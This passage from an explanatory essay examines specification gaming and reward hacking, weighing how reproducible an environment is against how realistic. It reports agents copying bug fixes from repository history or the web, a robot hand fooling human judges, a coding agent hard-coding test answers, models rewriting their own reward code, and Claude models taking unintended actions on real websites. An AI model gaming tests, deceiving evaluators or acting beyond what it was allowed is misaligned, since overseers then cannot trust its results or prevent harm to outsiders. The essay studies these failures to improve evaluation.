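A frozen repository gives every agent the same files and tests, so other researchers can rerun a task years later. But somebody has already fixed the bug. Copying that fix from the project's later history is a simulation shortcut, because a programmer facing a new bug has no finished repair to look up. Deleting the history removes one source of answers, but a model may also reproduce the fix from its training data. Gui counts this as honest work because the knowledge was already in the model.

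Connecting a frozen task to the live internet creates another leak, since the fix is usually public. According to Luo and colleagues, the software company Cursor audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the model looked up the solution online in 57% of them and took it from the repository's history in 9%. Blocking the network prevents the lookup, but it also removes the documentation and discussions that programmers use every day, which can make a task much harder. In one engineering task, three models had passed by downloading an existing description of a robot. After Luo and colleagues cut off the internet, only one of nine new attempts succeeded.

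Researchers who test agents on websites face the same choice, between a frozen copy and the live site. Suppose an agent must order the cheapest kettle from an online shop. On a frozen copy of the shop, researchers know which kettle is cheapest and can undo the order by restoring the copy. On the live site, prices may change between one agent's test and the next, in which case the two agents face different tasks and the original answer may no longer be correct. The live site also has sold-out products and redesigned pages, which the agent will encounter in use. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, names this variability as an obstacle to reproducible evaluation and recommends keeping complete records of what each agent did. Others can use these records to inspect a run, but they cannot repeat it once the site has changed.

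Agents on live websites can also place real orders. Xu distinguishes low-risk actions, such as looking something up, from ones that are hard to reverse, such as payments, and recommends extra checks or human approval for the latter. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. These decisions protect outsiders from agents' mistakes, but the companies then need another way to learn how agents behave on live sites.

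## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cases by which part of the environment failed and whether the same behaviour could work anywhere else.

| Case | Part exploited | How people noticed | Repair | Could it work outside the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | Numerical integration | Impossible speed | Better integration method | No |
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Number handling in the simulator | Near-perfect scores almost at once | Corrected simulator | No |
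| Evolved radio | Stray radio signals and a very short test | Unsteady signal on an oscilloscope | None reported | Only near a similar signal |
| Lego stacking | Reward for the brick's height | Not reported | New reward | Yes |
| CoastRunners | Reward for hitting targets | Boat circled instead of racing | None reported | Yes, if targets reappeared |
| Q*bert | Bug in the game | Watching the agent | None reported | No |
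| StarCraft II escape | Wrapper | Watching the agents | New boundary rule | No |
| NetHack Oracle | Success check | Watching the agent | Check for hallucination | No |
| Minecraft phantom items | Game bug and success check | Not reported | Different starting policy | No |
| Humanoid on its hips | Missing height cutoff | Feet hardly touched the ground | Standard cutoff prevents it | Perhaps |
| Box surfing | Force that moved the agents | Seekers rode on boxes | Left in place | No |
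| Doom world model | Wrong predictions | Monsters stopped firing | More randomness | No |
| Sakana's GPU programs | Evaluation code | Outside users reran them | Stronger tests | No |
| Software repair tasks | Fix left in the project's history | Reading recorded runs | Deleted history | Not for a new bug |

Researchers rarely discovered the problem from the score alone. Feldt's team became suspicious because its scores were too good, but in most of the other cases somebody had to look at what the agent was doing.

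Even then, the same behaviour can have different causes. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows this in a small grid world with pits the agent should avoid. When the researchers changed the reward for falling into a pit to +20, the best policy was to head for the nearest pit, and the agent learned to do so in all ten runs. With a reward of +5, the agent also went to the pit, although avoiding it would have earned more. The reward was at fault at +20, but at +5 the agent had not learned well enough, like Irpan's HalfCheetah on its back. The researchers at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking. They could correct the mistake because the grid world was small enough to calculate the best policy exactly, which is impossible for most of the environments in the table.

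### Choosing the best score also chooses error

A simple selection effect explains part of what the cases have in common. Suppose that

simulated score = true quality + error

and that the error is independent of quality. Some candidates score well because they are good and others because the error happens to favour them. A search that keeps the highest score cannot tell these apart, so its winner will usually have a favourable error as well as good quality. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, then on average

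real lead = apparent lead × V(quality) ÷ (V(quality) + V(error))

where each lead is the winner's distance above the average candidate and V is the variance, the square of the spread. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this formula for language models trained on a learned reward. With equal spreads, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. If the error's spread is three times as large, the fraction is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or one tenth.

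Here is what the formula predicts for the best of 100 candidates when true quality has a spread of 10 points:

| Spread of the error | Apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.5 | 17.7 |
| 30 | 79.3 | 7.9 |

The less accurate simulator's winner appears more than twice as good as the more accurate simulator's winner, but its actual performance is less than half as good. Similarly, the controllers that scored highest inside the Doom world model did worst in the real game.

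But the formula is too optimistic for many of the cases, because it implies that more searching always helps at least a little. With an error spread of 30, the best of 10,000 candidates would have a real lead of 12.2 points, up from 7.9. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that true reward would never fall if this were the only effect, but in its experiments true reward rose and then fell.

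One reason is that errors from bugs are not normally distributed. The Q*bert bug was worth nearly a million points in a game where the same network otherwise scored about 2,000. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that normally distributed errors do only weak damage, while distributions with more frequent extreme errors can do much more.

Errors may also depend on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which quality has a spread of 1. The error has a spread of 2 for mediocre candidates (quality between −1 and 1) and is zero for everyone else. Only one candidate in a billion has a true quality of 6, but more than one in a thousand is mediocre and scores 6 by luck. Selecting for even higher scores therefore never yields a quality much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.) Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025),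 however, find in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both quality and error are rare.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) separates ordinary noise from "extremal" failures, in which a measure works within the usual range but fails outside it. A researcher can allow for noise by discounting high scores, but this does not produce a better candidate. Extremal failures, such as those of the physicists' carbon model and Feldt's simulator, are harder to anticipate.

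### Pan and colleagues' experiments on capability

If selection causes the problem, stronger optimisation might make it worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this on four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they defined a true reward and at least one flawed substitute, or proxy, making nine proxies in all. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true reward. To vary the agents' capability, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

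As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five it fell suddenly at a particular size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short journey times but the proxy favoured a high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. For example, suppose 20 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and letting one more merge would slow all 21 to 22. Stopping that car keeps the other 20 at 25, so the average across all 21 is 23.8, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

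In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded survival without shooting caused no such problem. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the game score. However, some agents found a simulator bug that held the plane at the start while time went on, so they survived without flying.

The count of five depends on how the researchers defined the true reward and measured capability. For the diabetic patient, they defined the true reward as low cost. Larger networks reduced the medical risk but used more insulin, so the researchers counted them as worse, although a patient who cared only about health would have preferred them. With a second Riverraid proxy, the true reward did not drop as networks grew, but it rose and then fell with longer training.

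The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some where the true reward fell, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have missed the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Their three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one between 45% and 89% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. Each detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

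### What later work found about capability

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that the risks of reward hacking scale directly with capability. The measurements are less consistent. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally gamed impossible coding tasks more often, but newer Claude models did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one environment, hacking appeared only above a certain model size.

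Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as joining two database tables or grouping the rows. Hidden tests combined the same features. The researchers measured gaming as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

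Almost all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible and hidden tests. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the test inputs, but the gap also includes honest mistakes. When an agent passes every visible test, the gap is the share of hidden tests it fails, and a weaker programmer would fail more of them even without gaming the tests. The result is therefore weak evidence that stronger models game less.

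*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) helps explain why the trend can go either way. During training, small language models solved problems properly for a while, and some then returned to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to learning, the hacking returned sooner. Easier problems stopped it from returning in one model but not in another, which still solved fewer of those problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* similarly found that models that almost never gamed standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

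A more capable agent can find more exploits, but it can also earn more reward by doing the task properly. Which effect is larger depends on how hard the task and the exploit are. Training also affects how often models game their tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base and found gaming rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning. Other parts of their training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons, which is the sounder position on present evidence.

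### Testing four claims about reproducibility and realism

Determinism creates shortcuts mainly in Atari games, where agents can memorise action sequences. The CoastRunners boat's shortcut needed only targets that reappeared, and the Q*bert bug still worked in some games with random starts. Determinism more reliably makes shortcuts easy to verify, because the behaviour can be replayed, as the contrast between Sims's swimmers and Layzell's radios shows. A person still has to recognise the replayed behaviour as a shortcut.

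**Better physics simulation removes some shortcuts but takes more computation.** This was true of Sims's swimmers. For the ANYmal robot, the main extra work was measuring the motors. Box surfing and the flipped Lego brick did not come from faults in the physics engine, so a better engine would not have prevented them.

**Realism adds new things to exploit.** The evolved radio is the clearest example. Human judges can add weaknesses too. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added visual cues to help the judges see depth.

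These exploits arose because the search had access to the radio signals or the human judges. ANYmal's policies learned in simulation and ran on the robot without further training, so they could not adapt to quirks of the laboratory. A realistic test after training mostly exposes shortcuts the system has already learned. Language models are an exception, because an agent with internet access can look for a way around the task during the test.

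Repairs can make new scores incomparable with old ones, depending on how many runs they affect. Sticky actions and the restored contact penalty in Humanoid can change the score of almost any run. The new boundary in StarCraft II affects only units that cross it, so a recorded battle in which none did would keep its score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reduced gaming from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs by restricting what agents could reach, without lowering their success at the tasks. NetHack's repaired Oracle task was released under a new name, which left the old scores comparable with each other, though not very informative.

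### When the two aims conflict

Reproducibility and realism conflict when an important part of the task cannot be stored or recomputed. A laboratory can publish its code, but others cannot copy the exact wear on its robot's fingertips, and a frozen copy of a website does not show new prices. Researchers then have to choose between reproducibility and realism, or use a simulator for development and a real system for the final test.

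The aims are compatible when the simulator lacks only variation that a program can generate. Sticky actions and domain randomisation both generate this variation from a random seed, which another laboratory can reuse. If a memorised Atari sequence has a 6% chance of running on time under sticky actions, its chance of doing so on all of five new seeds is less than one in a million.

The test seeds must differ from the training seeds, or the agent could memorise them as well. Researchers can publish the test seeds afterwards. The variation also has to resemble the real task, unlike the doubled noise in the Khepera simulator.

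How realistic an environment is depends on what it is meant to represent. Castro points out that random starts depart from the Atari console's original design. But they make the emulator a better stand-in for tasks in which conditions vary.

### When a loophole does not matter

According to Krakovna and colleagues, it does not matter to a researcher developing learning algorithms whether an agent achieves its objective through a loophole. But specification gaming is a failure for someone who wants the bricks stacked, and the fault lies in the task specification, not in the algorithm.

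This distinction is fair, but a loophole can distort a benchmark comparison even when nobody cares about the game. Only one of three training runs with the same settings found the million-point bug in Q*bert, so luck could have decided which of two algorithms looked better. For a similar reason, the Go-Explore team removed sequences that used the treasure room bug. Castro also argues that the purpose of Atari research is to develop methods that work on other problems. A score that depends on a bug in one game is poor evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

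Krakovna and colleagues warn against dismissing simulator bugs as irrelevant to the real world. They see the underlying problem as a false assumption by the designer. They imagine a system for managing real traffic whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes. An agent capable enough to find one could exploit it just as a simulated robot exploits a physics bug.

### What collected anecdotes can prove

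Most of the older cases come from collections of striking stories, so we cannot tell from them how often specification gaming occurs. Lehman and colleagues and Dharna and colleagues did not count the experiments in which nothing strange happened. The 60 examples on DeepMind's list in 2020 could have come from 600 experiments or 60,000.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute make this objection to research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield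 and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour occurred and in what circumstances, alongside any striking example.

The usual reply is that an anecdote can be an existence proof. One hallucinated Oracle is enough to show that NetHack's success check was unsound, and the designers could fix the check without knowing how many agents would have exploited it. This reply is stronger for specification gaming than for scheming or ape language, because identifying specification gaming requires no theory of what the agent understood. Anyone can see that a brick is upside down and, in a deterministic simulator, replay the moment it turned over.

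But Lehman and colleagues write that the variety of their stories highlights how common such surprises are, and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI. Stories selected for being surprising cannot establish either claim. It is more telling that different methods found similar exploits, such as the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows and the humanoid that slid on its hips. That suggests some shortcuts are easy to find, though it doesn't show how often they occur.

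Researchers have begun to measure how often language models exploit loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in games so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Reading a planted solution file reliably helped agents win, but they often failed to win by exploiting a planted bug in the game's logic. Such tests use loopholes chosen by researchers, which may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

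Rates also depend on what counts as gaming. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of models playing chess against a strong program because its definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad moves. *EvalSafetyGap* advises against pooling rates for different kinds of hacking. It asks researchers to state what they counted, whether the agent could see the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs they made, how they identified an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

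*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded two studies of reward hacking and found a "consistent weak positive signal". In one, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward code in an environment they had not trained on. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behavior. According to the review, such a series of environments may not arise naturally.

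No comparable rates exist for the simulated creatures and robots of earlier decades, and the rates probably cannot be calculated now because researchers recorded so few of those cases.
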